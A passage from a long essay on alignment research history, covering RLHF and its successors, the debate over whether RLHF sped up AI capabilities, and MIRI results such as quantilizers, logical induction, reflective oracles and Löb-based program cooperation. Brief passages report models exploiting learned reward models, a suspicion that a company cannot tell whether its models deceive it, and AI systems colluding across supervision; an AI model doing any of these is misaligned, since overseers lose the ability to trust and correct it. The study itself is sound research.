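The separation between parts also saved money. Ouyang and colleagues trained language models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion weights, and used reward models with 6 billion weights for all three. The largest reward models had been unstable, and a smaller one could replace them because training the language model used only the reward model's score.

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. When answering from a given text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of responses, against 41% for GPT-3. Training the largest version took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues presented this as good news for alignment, since developers might not adopt a technique that made their models worse or cost too much. They said that perhaps the model's greatest limitation was that it usually does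 what the user asks, even when this is harmful. For example, when asked for toxic text, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

### What its inventors wanted it for

Christiano (2023) explains his motives in a retrospective post, *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He says that since 2015 he has thought the simplest plausible strategy for alignment is to have people, perhaps with AI assistance, evaluate a model's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and to train the model on those evaluations. He expected simple versions of this to run into trouble because consequences are hard to evaluate and a system that turns on its makers may do so too quickly for anyone to correct it.

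Iterated amplification was one of his proposed remedies. But before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical for more mundane reasons, so they had no interest in the deeper difficulties or their remedies. RLHF was meant to remove that practical objection. He planned to apply it to language models in the first half of 2018 and to have a prototype of amplification by the end of that year. He says both estimates were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. His colleague Geoffrey Irving started the larger language-model team in 2018 with a similar plan to begin with RLHF and then go beyond it using debate.

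Ouyang and colleagues still described RLHF as "an important building block in several proposals to align superhuman systems". They cited debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling. In the last of these, people evaluate each new system with help from AI assistants they have already trained. All three proposals depend on people being able, with enough help, to supervise systems more capable than themselves. RLHF does not need that premise as long as people can recognise a good response.

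### Replacing the parts

Once RLHF worked, researchers began to replace its parts.

The human judge was the easiest part of learning from human feedback to replace. In 2022 Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, published Constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares pairs of responses against written principles and engineers fit a reward model to its choices as if a person had made them. This substitution requires little change. The prompt in *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) gives the model a conversation, two possible responses and the name of a principle, and tells it to judge by that principle alone and answer only "A" or "B", which is the same information a contractor would have supplied with a click.

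Other researchers removed the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues note that for a fixed reward $r$, the best possible policy under the drift penalty has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Solving this for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}+c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. So any trained model already contains the reward for which it would be the best policy. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $c(x)$ cancels, and the loss becomes

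$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\rho(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\rho(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

Engineers can minimise this directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced this method, direct preference optimization (DPO), in 2023. According to *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting models to new languages, two variants soon followed. Identity policy optimization keeps the pairs but does not assume a reward model. Kahneman–Tversky optimization also drops the pairs, learning from single outputs that someone has marked as desirable or undesirable.

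A third change was to have a program compute the score. Before RLHF, researchers had already trained translation systems on automatic measures of overlap with a reference translation, and Ziegler and colleagues turned to human judgement because they thought such measures were poor proxies for what people want. Automatic checks work better when they closely match the goal, as with a mathematics problem that has a known answer or a program that must pass tests. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a reasoning model, R1-Zero, on such rule-based rewards. It avoided a learned reward model because it had found that language models learn to exploit one during large-scale training. For its main model, R1, it used automatic checks for reasoning tasks and went back to reward models for general requests.

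| Variant | Who or what judges | What gives the score | How the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF as in InstructGPT | People, comparing outputs | A reward model | Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty |
| AI feedback | A model, comparing outputs | A reward model | The same |
| Direct preference optimization | People or a model, comparing outputs | Nothing separate | A loss on the comparisons |
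| Kahneman–Tversky optimization | People or a model, marking single outputs | Nothing separate | A loss on the marks |
| Automatic checks | A test or an answer key | A program | Reinforcement learning |

RLHF as in InstructGPT and training on automatic checks share only reinforcement learning, which is much older than either. Researchers could get from one to the other without redesigning the whole system, because each change left the other parts alone. This is good evidence that separability helped the method outlast its original agenda. It also means that human judgement, the reason alignment researchers cared about the method, was as easy to remove as any other part.

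What the largest companies do in 2026 is harder to establish, because they publish less about it. The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, replying to Ngo under *What just happened?*, said that he now publishes less of his work because some of it applies obvious techniques to the company's own training system, some would reveal proprietary details of that system, and some makes the models more valuable commercially. He and Ngo both treat the division between tasks with checkable answers and tasks without them as central to current training. Ngo thinks that grading the uncheckable ones may be the next bottleneck for capabilities. He also says that after Anthropic replaced human feedback with AI feedback, it had its models write evaluations, look for one another's weaknesses and help people answer questions. He suspects that the company now relies on AI help so heavily that it can't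 keep track of whether its models are deceiving it.

### Did RLHF speed up capabilities?

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. Analysts at the bank UBS called this the fastest growth of any consumer internet application they could recall. If RLHF was responsible for that growth, an alignment project helped start a commercial race that many alignment researchers feared.

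Christiano argued in January 2023 that RLHF had mattered little to companies' revenue so far. Training a model to imitate good responses worked nearly as well, he thought, and other hacks could fix many of the obvious problems. He expected RLHF to matter more over time, but thought somebody would have developed it by then anyway. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, including early language-model training, had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

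Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Christiano posted *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT's success was equivalent to investing about $10 billion in capabilities research. Christiano replied that ChatGPT had succeeded because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use, when few people realised how good language models had become. He believed the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had instead trained it on examples of good conversations.

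Ngo sides with Habryka, mainly on evidence from InstructGPT. He quotes OpenAI's statement that labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and adds in brackets, citing the paper's first figure, that OpenAI had trained the larger model with supervised fine-tuning. If so, RLHF would have beaten imitation with less than a hundredth of the parameters, which would be very strong evidence against Christiano.

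But Ngo has misread the figure. It shows how often labellers preferred each model's outputs to those of a supervised baseline, a 175-billion-parameter model trained on example responses. The model that lost to the small InstructGPT was plain GPT-3, as the abstract and the figure's caption make clear. The result shows that fine-tuning on human data helps a great deal, which Christiano did not deny, but it is not a direct comparison between RLHF and imitation.

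Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT won about 73% of its comparisons with their supervised baseline. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that is a lead of about 1.0 points, and the 85% win rate over plain GPT-3 is a lead of about 1.7. If preferences follow the formula exactly, and if both figures are for the largest InstructGPT, reinforcement learning contributed somewhat more than half of the total improvement and imitation contributed the rest. On this estimate, imitation was not "nearly as good" by the labellers' standards, though more example responses might have narrowed the gap. Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation organisation METR, suggested to Ngo that the result was probably overfitted to the labellers. Ouyang and colleagues had partly checked for this with new labellers who had produced none of the training data. The new labellers preferred InstructGPT about as often, but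 they came from the same two vendors.

The other evidence in the dispute is weaker. Christiano pointed to two OpenAI models from 2022, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI had trained 003 with RLHF and 002 without it, and he had seen comparisons that showed only a modest difference. But as a commenter pointed out, OpenAI had trained 002 on the model outputs that human reviewers rated highest. This is a cruder form of learning from human feedback, so the comparison is weak evidence about what imitation alone can do. Other commenters added that the two models may have learned from different data.

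Habryka's example was the chatbot that Microsoft released in its Bing search engine in February 2023, which called itself Sydney and became notorious for hostile replies. He described it as economically unviable and took it as a sign of what a chatbot is like without RLHF. Ngo repeats as fact that Sydney "wasn't trained with RLHF", but Habryka said his claim rested on guesses by the pseudonymous writer Gwern about how Microsoft had built it.

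The disagreement about size narrowed once Habryka and Christiano compared definitions. Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano said he was probably happy to agree, and guessed that the increase would bring general AI forward by one or two weeks. He estimated one to four weeks for the whole decision to release ChatGPT. Habryka thought the money would speed up general AI three to five times as much as the average dollar, because more of it would go directly towards building it. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies. These estimates are fragile, since both men were guessing how investment responds to an unprecedented product.

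They disagreed more about whether someone else would have developed RLHF. Christiano thought that John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would obviously have arrived at RLHF or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman was partly motivated by safety and might have held back if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF was removing an obstacle to commercial use. Ngo extends the point to other companies. At DeepMind, Irving led the development of an RLHF chatbot called Sparrow after moving from OpenAI. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had expected the method to fail because it seemed too easy, but later said that a real chatbot needed it. So the people who might have built RLHF if Christiano hadn't often shared his worries, and each could excuse their own work by pointing to the others.

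The record from before ChatGPT favours Christiano on this point, at least in the long run. Ziegler and colleagues mention that Florian Böhm's group had independently learned a reward from human evaluations of summaries and trained a model on it in the same year. Given the older work on rankings and the several known ways to do each step, some company would very likely have put the pieces together by the mid-2020s. Whether one would have done so by 2022 is less clear. Modularity counts against the inventors here, because an outsider who can easily pick up the parts could probably have assembled them too.

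### What came after RLHF

Christiano defended RLHF partly on the grounds that it had done little harm. He also said that researchers cannot productively work on the harder problems until someone has implemented the basic solution, and that debate and recursive reward modelling build directly on it. Ngo replies that "to a first approximation, this next thing never came". He knows of only two attempts at more principled research on scalable oversight at OpenAI, and says neither went very far.

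Some of the promised work on scalable oversight did follow. OpenAI researchers used RLHF to train a model to summarise whole books, a task that is hard for people to judge directly, and Christiano's team began to study simple settings in which people needed AI help with subtasks. Anthropic had a scalable oversight team in 2026. Its head defended Christiano's decision to start with RLHF, arguing that researchers who went straight to debate could not have told whether any success came from the debate or from the human labels. But none of this work amounts to the established method of scalable oversight that the agenda promised.

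RLHF's interface would have accepted such a method. A person assisted by several copies of a model could have supplied the comparisons instead of an unassisted contractor, with no other change to the system, and Christiano had more or less planned this. Companies instead used whatever gave usable judgements most cheaply, which meant AI models and, where possible, automatic tests. An interface lets developers replace a part without caring about its purpose, so they will adopt a better judge only if they have a reason to pay for one.

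Ngo's explanation is that researchers were rationalising work they wanted to do for other reasons. Christiano offered a less damning one in the discussion of his retrospective. He found the most compelling argument against his work's impact to be that most of the follow-up to RLHF hadn't worked very well with GPT-3. If so, the harder methods needed stronger models than he had when he was trying to build them.

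## What a theorem gives to people who reject the agenda behind it

Engineers could use RLHF without adopting the agenda behind it because its parts connected to the rest of a system in simple ways. A theorem is even easier to separate from its agenda. It has the form "if these hypotheses hold, this conclusion follows", and anyone can check the proof without deciding whether MIRI's agent foundations programme was right in its core bet that theory must come before advanced AI.

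Using a theorem is harder than checking it, because the conclusion applies to a real system only if the hypotheses are at least roughly true of that system. Someone who rejects the agenda can therefore accept the proof and still have no use for the result.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer in 2016 as an alternative to agents that always take the highest-scoring action. The score is usually only a stand-in for what people want, so the highest-scoring action may be a bad one. If the score is a company's reported profits, for example, the highest-scoring plan may well be fraud.

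A quantilizer starts from a base distribution $P$, which gives the probability of each action under some ordinary way of behaving, such as a typical employee's. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the best fraction $q$ of the probability, and picks at random from what remains. With $q = 0.01$, this is roughly like asking typical employees for 1,000 plans, keeping the ten best, and picking one of those at random.

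Alex Turner and Prasad Tadepalli write the definition out in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). An action $x$ above the cut-off gets probability $P(x)/q$, an action below it gets zero, and actions exactly at the cut-off share whatever probability is left. Dividing by $q$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. So the quantilizer's distribution $Q$ satisfies

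$$Q(x) \le \frac{P(x)}{q} \quad\text{for every action } x.$$

Now let $c(x) \ge 0$ be the harm that action $x$ does. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_x Q(x)\,c(x) \;\le\; \sum_x \frac{P(x)}{q}\,c(x) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_P[c].$$

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution. The bound holds for every non-negative cost function, including ones that capture harms the designers never thought of, so nobody has to know the true cost function.

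Suppose $q = 0.01$ and $c$ is 1 for a disaster and 0 otherwise. If employees cause a disaster in one decision out of 1,000, the base cost is 0.001 and the bound is $0.001/0.01 = 0.1$, so a quantilizer based on their decisions causes a disaster in at most one decision out of ten. It reaches that rate only if every disastrous plan ranks in the top 1%, which could happen if cheating scores well. If disasters had nothing to do with the score, the rate would stay at one in 1,000. An agent that always takes the top-scoring plan has no such limit. If that plan is a disaster, the agent chooses it every time, however rarely an employee would.

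One in ten is not very reassuring. A larger $q$ tightens the bound, but at $q = 0.5$ the quantilizer only picks from the better half of what employees would do anyway. The bounds also multiply across successive choices, so an agent that quantilizes three steps in a row at $q = 0.01$ has a bound of a million times the base cost for the whole sequence.

The proof needs few assumptions, but the guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. If employees cause disasters in 2% of decisions, the theorem still holds, but its upper bound on the probability of disaster is 2, which rules nothing out because no probability exceeds 1.

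It fails in a less obvious way if the cost has no upper limit. Suppose one plan in a billion does damage of a trillion on the same scale. That plan alone adds 1,000 to the base cost, but a test of a million sampled plans would miss it 99.9% of the time. The testers might report a base cost of 0.001 and a bound of 0.1 when the true bound is above 100,000. If the damage grows fast enough as plans get rarer, the expected cost of the base distribution is infinite and there is no bound.

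In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI explain the appeal of choosing at random with a large heap of apples, one of them rotten. A randomly chosen apple is very likely safe, even if the person choosing cannot vouch for any particular one. They then ask, "Where do 'trusted' distributions come from?" A pretrained language model is one candidate because it approximates what people would write, but that includes fraudulent emails.

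A few researchers outside MIRI took up the idea. Tom Everitt and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), adapted it to agents whose reward signal is sometimes wrong. Their agent treats any state with a reward above a threshold as good enough and chooses among such states at random. They did not settle how an agent could set the threshold for itself. Turner and Tadepalli reused the definition as one of the decision procedures covered by their theory of power-seeking.

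Developers have been less interested. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers agents that optimize "less strongly", and credits Taylor and colleagues with the idea. It concludes that this would restrict all of an agent's planning and reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, which can be true even if the proof is correct.

### Logical induction

Logical induction is MIRI's theorem about reasoners who have not had time to finish a calculation. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant and four colleagues imagine a stock market in mathematical statements. A share pays \$1 if its statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents represents a belief of 50%. Every day a slow process proves a few more statements, and the reasoner posts new prices. They call the reasoner a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit these prices.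 A trader exploits them if its possible losses stay below some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. A trader is efficient if a computer can work out its strategy for day $n$ in polynomial time, which means time that grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

Many sensible properties follow from this one requirement. Take statements of the form "the digit of $\pi$ at this enormous position is a 7". Nobody has time to calculate the digits, but about one in ten should be a 7. If the market kept pricing such shares at 30 cents, a trader could keep selling them and make 20 cents a share on average, so the price has to settle near 10 cents. Similarly, suppose a trader can recognise a pattern by which $\varphi$ implies $\psi$, but $\varphi$ costs 60 cents and $\psi$ costs 40. The trader can sell $\varphi$, buy $\psi$ and safely keep 20 cents, because $\psi$ pays out whenever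 $\varphi$ does.

Philosophers have long defended the laws of probability by arguing that anyone whose betting odds break them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. Garrabrant and colleagues make a similar argument, but consider only bettors who can work out their bets in a reasonable time.

"Logical Induction" proves that logical inductors exist by constructing one. A program can list all the efficient traders. The algorithm gives each trader a budget, blocks any trade that might lose more than the budget, and combines the traders into one fund in which later traders have smaller and smaller stakes. This keeps the fund's total possible loss finite. Each day the algorithm looks for prices at which the fund can gain almost nothing, however the statements turn out. If the fund would buy a share, the price goes up until the fund stops buying or the price reaches \$1, where buying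 cannot make a profit. If the fund would sell, the price goes down in the same way. The traders' orders must vary continuously with the prices, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices works for all the statements at once. The fund's total gain is therefore finite, which means no single trader can make unlimited profits. If one did, the fund would too, because the other traders' losses are limited.

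The algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantees concern only the long run. It will eventually assign sensible probabilities to the digits of $\pi$, but the theorem does not specify when. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch, who helped write the original paper, and David Krueger identify two gaps that an engineer would want filled. The theory sets no upper limit on what a reasoner with limited computing power can do, and it gives no useful estimate of how much computing a given task will take.

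People have reused the form of the criterion more than the algorithm. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) consider agents that face repeated decisions, such as bets on digits of $\pi$ or games against each other, without being able to work out every relevant mathematical fact. Such an agent is rational if it keeps testing every efficiently computable hypothesis about how to get high rewards and follows those that yield the rewards they predict. As with the market, the criterion is whether some efficient competitor would do better, not how the reasoner compares with one that knows everything. Oesterheld and Conitzer were at Carnegie Mellon, but Demski was at MIRI, so this is only partly a case of use by outsiders.

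In *Math for AI safety*, an invitation to other mathematicians, Lionel Levine (2026) suggests that a program could also use the price of the statement "my opponent will cooperate" to decide how far to trust an unfamiliar program before it has proved anything about it. So far this is only a suggestion.

### Reflective oracles and the grain of truth

Logical induction is about one reasoner with too little time, but more time does not help when two reasoners try to predict each other. If program A decides what to do by simulating program B, and B decides by simulating A, neither finishes. Even if they could, a program that predicted its own output could do the opposite and make the prediction false.

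Benya Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano dealt with this in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). An oracle, in the theory of computation, is an imaginary device that a program can ask questions and that always answers. Theirs answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. A question $(T, x, p)$ asks whether program $T$, given input $x$, outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. In the version used by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, an oracle $O$ is reflective if, for every question,

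$$\Pr[T^O(x)=1] > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=1, \qquad \Pr[T^O(x)=0] > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=0.$$

When neither condition applies, the oracle may answer at random. For example, a program might ask whether it is more likely than not to output 1, then do the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no would also be wrong. But if the oracle tosses a fair coin to answer, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. This probability equals $p$, so neither condition applies and there is no contradiction.

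Fallenstein and colleagues proved that reflective oracles exist, but their argument did not show how to find one. Leike and colleagues gave an algorithm that constructs one in the limit. For each $k$, it considers tables of answers to the first $k$ questions, rounded to multiples of $2^{-k}$. It runs the programs in those questions for at most $k$ steps and discards any table that breaks the conditions. Rounding a true reflective oracle always gives a table that meets them, so at least one table always remains, and the answers converge as $k$ grows. No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, and someone running this algorithm can't tell how close the current answers are to the final ones.

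They applied the oracles to a problem in economics. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied people who play the same game repeatedly, hold beliefs about each other's strategies, and play the best response to those beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if each player's beliefs give some probability to the others' actual strategies, a condition called a "grain of truth", play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain noticeably by changing strategy alone. It is hard to find a set of strategies that meets this condition, because the set must also contain the best response to everything in it. Usually it doesn't, because a player who can predict all the strategies in a set tends to need a cleverer strategy than any of them.

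Leike and colleagues illustrate this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the only possible strategies are to cooperate until some chosen round, or until the other player defects, and then to defect forever. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is also in the set. But if the set also includes tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response may fall outside it. For over twenty years, the only sets researchers found that worked were small, and they proved several impossibility results.

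Reflective oracles allow a very large set of strategies, consisting of all programs that can consult the oracle. To find the best response to such programs, a player needs to know how likely they are to take each action, and the oracle supplies this information. The best response is therefore also a program that consults the oracle, so it belongs to the set. Players who don't know the rules of the game may never risk the actions that would show their beliefs to be wrong. Leike and colleagues also proved that such players still approach an equilibrium if they use Thompson sampling, which means drawing one hypothesis at random according to current beliefs and acting for a while as if it were true.

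Jan Leike was then at the Australian National University, and the problem came from economists, so the result had an audience outside MIRI from the start. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct sequel. Marcus Hutter, who had never worked at MIRI, devised AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and gives more weight to the simpler ones. Leike and Taylor, who had written the 2016 paper, also worked on the sequel. Under this report's definition, their part continues the original work, and only Hutter's and Cole Wyeth's parts count as use by others.

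Wyeth and colleagues also found a fault in the earlier paper. Leike and colleagues had concentrated on unknown games and Thompson sampling, and so "did not fully correctly formulate or prove a solution" to the original problem, in which players play their best response. Wyeth and colleagues solved this problem, extended the oracles to programs with more than two possible outputs, and used them to build an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future actions.

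A team at Google offers a clearer example of use by outsiders. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) note that standard reinforcement learning assumes the world stays the same while an agent learns, which is false if the world contains other learning agents. AIXI has a related flaw, since it stands outside the world it is predicting. The team wants an agent that predicts its own actions along with everything else, because other agents will be predicting those actions. To make the agents' beliefs about each other consistent, they adapt reflective oracles, which they call "a landmark mathematical construction".

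An agent of this kind can cooperate without reading anyone's code. When it plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, choosing to cooperate is evidence that the copy will too, which gives it a reason to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues also argue that such an agent should expect others to resemble it, because a world of similar agents has a shorter description than a world of unrelated ones and therefore a higher prior probability.

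They reused the definition of a reflective oracle and the way it keeps best responses inside the set. They also took up one of MIRI's original six topics, how an agent should model a world that includes itself, citing Demski and Garrabrant. But they hope to give AI agents the social abilities needed for things like negotiation, and their argument doesn't depend on theory coming before advanced AI. Interest has continued, and *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) applied the oracles to the prediction method on which AIXI is based.

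### Cooperation by Löb's theorem

The fourth of MIRI's reused results is about programs that read each other's source code before playing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Mihály Bárász and colleagues developed it at a MIRI workshop in April 2013 and published it as *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014).

Moshe Tennenholtz had already shown in 2004 that such programs can cooperate. A program later nicknamed CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. No program can exploit it, but it defects even against a program that behaves identically and whose code differs by one space. FairBot, from the 2014 paper, cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic, a standard system of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. No program can exploit FairBot either, provided that everything provable in Peano arithmetic is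 true.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet. This is much less obvious, because each one's choice seems to depend on the other's. It follows from Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem is that if the system can prove $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, where $\Box\varphi$ means "there is a proof of $\varphi$", it can prove $\varphi$.

Let $\varphi$ be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of $\varphi$ exists, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, and so will cooperate. The formal system can prove this from the programs' code, so it proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$. By Löb's theorem it also proves $\varphi$, so both programs find the proof they need and cooperate.

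Löb's theorem has a short proof, which uses a statement that refers to itself:

1. Construct a statement $\psi$ that is equivalent to "if $\psi$ is provable, then $\varphi$".
2. Suppose $\psi$ is provable. The system can check that proof, so it can prove that $\psi$ is provable. Together with $\psi$ itself, this gives a proof of $\varphi$. So $\Box\psi \to \Box\varphi$.
3. By assumption $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, so $\Box\psi \to \varphi$. But that is what $\psi$ states, so the system has now proved $\psi$.
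4. Since $\psi$ is provable, $\varphi$ follows.

FairBot searches through proofs of any length, so it may never stop. Critch fixed this in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), which the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published in a revised form in 2019. His version looks only at proofs up to a length $k$, and two copies cooperate if $k$ is large enough. How large $k$ must be is still unknown, and Levine offers the question to mathematicians as an open problem because a practical answer would show how much computation this kind of cooperation takes. He notes that solving it means checking a condition that Critch's theorem requires and using a repaired version of the cooperation argument.

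The most thorough recent work is *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* by Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026). In 2022, Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell published a list of open problems without specifying the exact proof system that the programs use. Duclaux and colleagues chose a proof system and wrote the theory in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They resolved several of the open problems and found that one of the worked examples from 2022 was wrong.

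One of the open problems concerned DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), a version of FairBot with a limit on proof length. Its opponent, CupodBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. Duclaux and colleagues noticed that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other, and turns any proof into another proof of the same length. So the two programs must do opposite things when they meet. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

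Duclaux and colleagues reused the definitions and the proof technique, but they view the result differently. They worry about AI systems that supervise each other, as in debate, where cooperation between supervisor and supervised is collusion. They therefore studied programs that get only partial information about their opponents. In their simulated prisoner's dilemmas, more information led to more cooperation. They also proved that if a player can always switch to a program that looks the same to its opponent but acts differently, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game. So a developer who wants to prevent collusion might limit what AI systems can learn about one another.

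Other researchers have worked on the same problem without Löb's theorem. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer study programs like one that Oesterheld proposed in 2019. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, that program cooperates outright. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, until one of the simulated programs cooperates outright and the rest copy it. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this takes about 20 programs on average, and a program that always defects can exploit it 5% of the time. With three players, the number of simulations grows quickly because each one starts nearly two more on average.

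In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld showed that a proof-based FairBot and a simulation-based one cooperate with each other. Levine reports that supporters of simulation consider it more robust and less mind-bending than the argument from Löb's theorem.

The proof also appears in machine learning research. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), a paper on AI agents that take each other's strategies as input, includes the FairBot argument in an appendix. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), researchers have begun testing language models as players that write programs for these games and analyse their opponents' programs.

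Outsiders have used the work on program cooperation and reflective oracles more than logical induction. One possible reason, though three cases are too few to settle the matter, is that the first two gave better answers to problems that other fields had already stated exactly, in Tennenholtz's games and Kalai and Lehrer's condition. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) presented logical induction to philosophers, who had worried for decades about reasoners who cannot see every consequence of what they know. But philosophers had not agreed on what would count as solving that problem.

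### Is agent foundations worth doing?

Even the outsiders who use these results mostly use them to prove more theorems about idealised agents. None of the assumptions is close to being true of the AI systems that companies sell:

| Result | What it assumes | What current AI systems have |
|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | As much time as it takes | A limited amount of computing for each answer |
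| Reflective oracles | Every agent consults the same oracle, which no program can compute exactly | Separate networks with nothing like an oracle |
| Cooperation by Löb's theorem | Each program can read the other's code and prove what it will do | Weights that companies often keep secret, and whose effects nobody can prove much about |

Ngo thinks the work is valuable anyway. In the opening part of his history of the field, he counts the Löb result among several "very deep insights", though he admits that nobody has yet built on them in a way that makes their depth obvious. He believes that agent foundations is the only part of alignment that consistently aims at new scientific concepts. He acknowledges that he has a stake in it, since he now works on agent foundations himself, but says he was fairly dismissive of it for his first five years in the field.

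One reader replied that intelligence is probably too complicated for a theory like those in physics, so any such theory has to make wildly unrealistic assumptions. The reader thought even a closer study of human intelligence would be more relevant. Ngo answered that people could have said the same before Newton, Darwin or Turing, and that nobody expected life to have an explanation as simple as natural selection. He argued that it is hard to tell a messy subject from one that only seems messy because nobody understands it yet. Another reader added that very few people had seriously tried to find a simple theory of intelligence, compared with the number working to improve neural networks.

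Ngo's argument is a good reply to anyone who is sure that no simple theory exists. It is weaker as a reason to expect one, because his examples are all subjects where somebody found the theory, and he conceded that other subjects have stayed messy. It also gives no evidence on whether these theorems are steps towards such a theory. Astronomers could check the predictions of Newton's laws against the planets, whereas the closest link between these theorems and current AI is a suggestion by Meulemans and colleagues that their idealised agents resemble systems built on language models, which also use a single model to predict both their own actions and what they will observe.

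Another objection was that a deep theory of intelligence would help people build more capable systems as well as safer ones. One reader asked for an example of an insight that would be useful for alignment but not for capabilities. Ngo said he had intuitions about why conceptual work favours alignment, but admitted he still had to explain them. The Google team's work on reflective oracles is some evidence for the objection, because the team wants more capable agents.

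Ngo also defended MIRI's plan by arguing that it failed gracefully. Wei Dai, an early contributor to the field, had pointed out that MIRI once planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team. Ngo replied that the plan started with solving the theory and did not involve spending large sums on systems that nobody understood. When MIRI gave up, it left behind some mathematics that few people used and that probably did little harm. RLHF has had far more users, and people still argue about how much harm it did.

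One reader had joined MIRI as a research associate, hoping to work on decision theory, and said that the 2014 paper on program cooperation cites him for its main result. He thought agent foundations had little connection to the AI that companies are building now, and called it "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy. He left it to others to decide whether the field deserved money or prestige.

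## Research framed so that mainstream machine learning can use it

Outsiders mostly took up MIRI's theorems where another field had already stated a problem exactly. Mainstream machine learning also states its problems exactly, but in its own form. A typical paper has a task, usually a set of inputs with known right answers; a metric that scores a model's answers; and a baseline, the score that existing methods reach. It describes these in terms its readers already use, such as "fine-tuning" and "test accuracy". The closer a result comes to this form, the easier it is for machine learning researchers to understand.

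Framing a problem as a score to improve lets a newcomer start work and tell whether it is going well. A researcher trying to raise a score from 0.23 can check their progress every day, and needs no opinion about the future of AI. Someone looking for a utility function under which an agent accepts correction may not know after a month whether they are any closer.

A research result can be easy to separate from the agenda that produced it without being useful to mainstream machine learning. Reflective oracles are easy to use outside MIRI's agenda, but a researcher who trains neural networks has no experiment to run on them. Several alignment researchers have therefore tried to restate their problems as tasks that can be scored.

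### Weak-to-strong generalization

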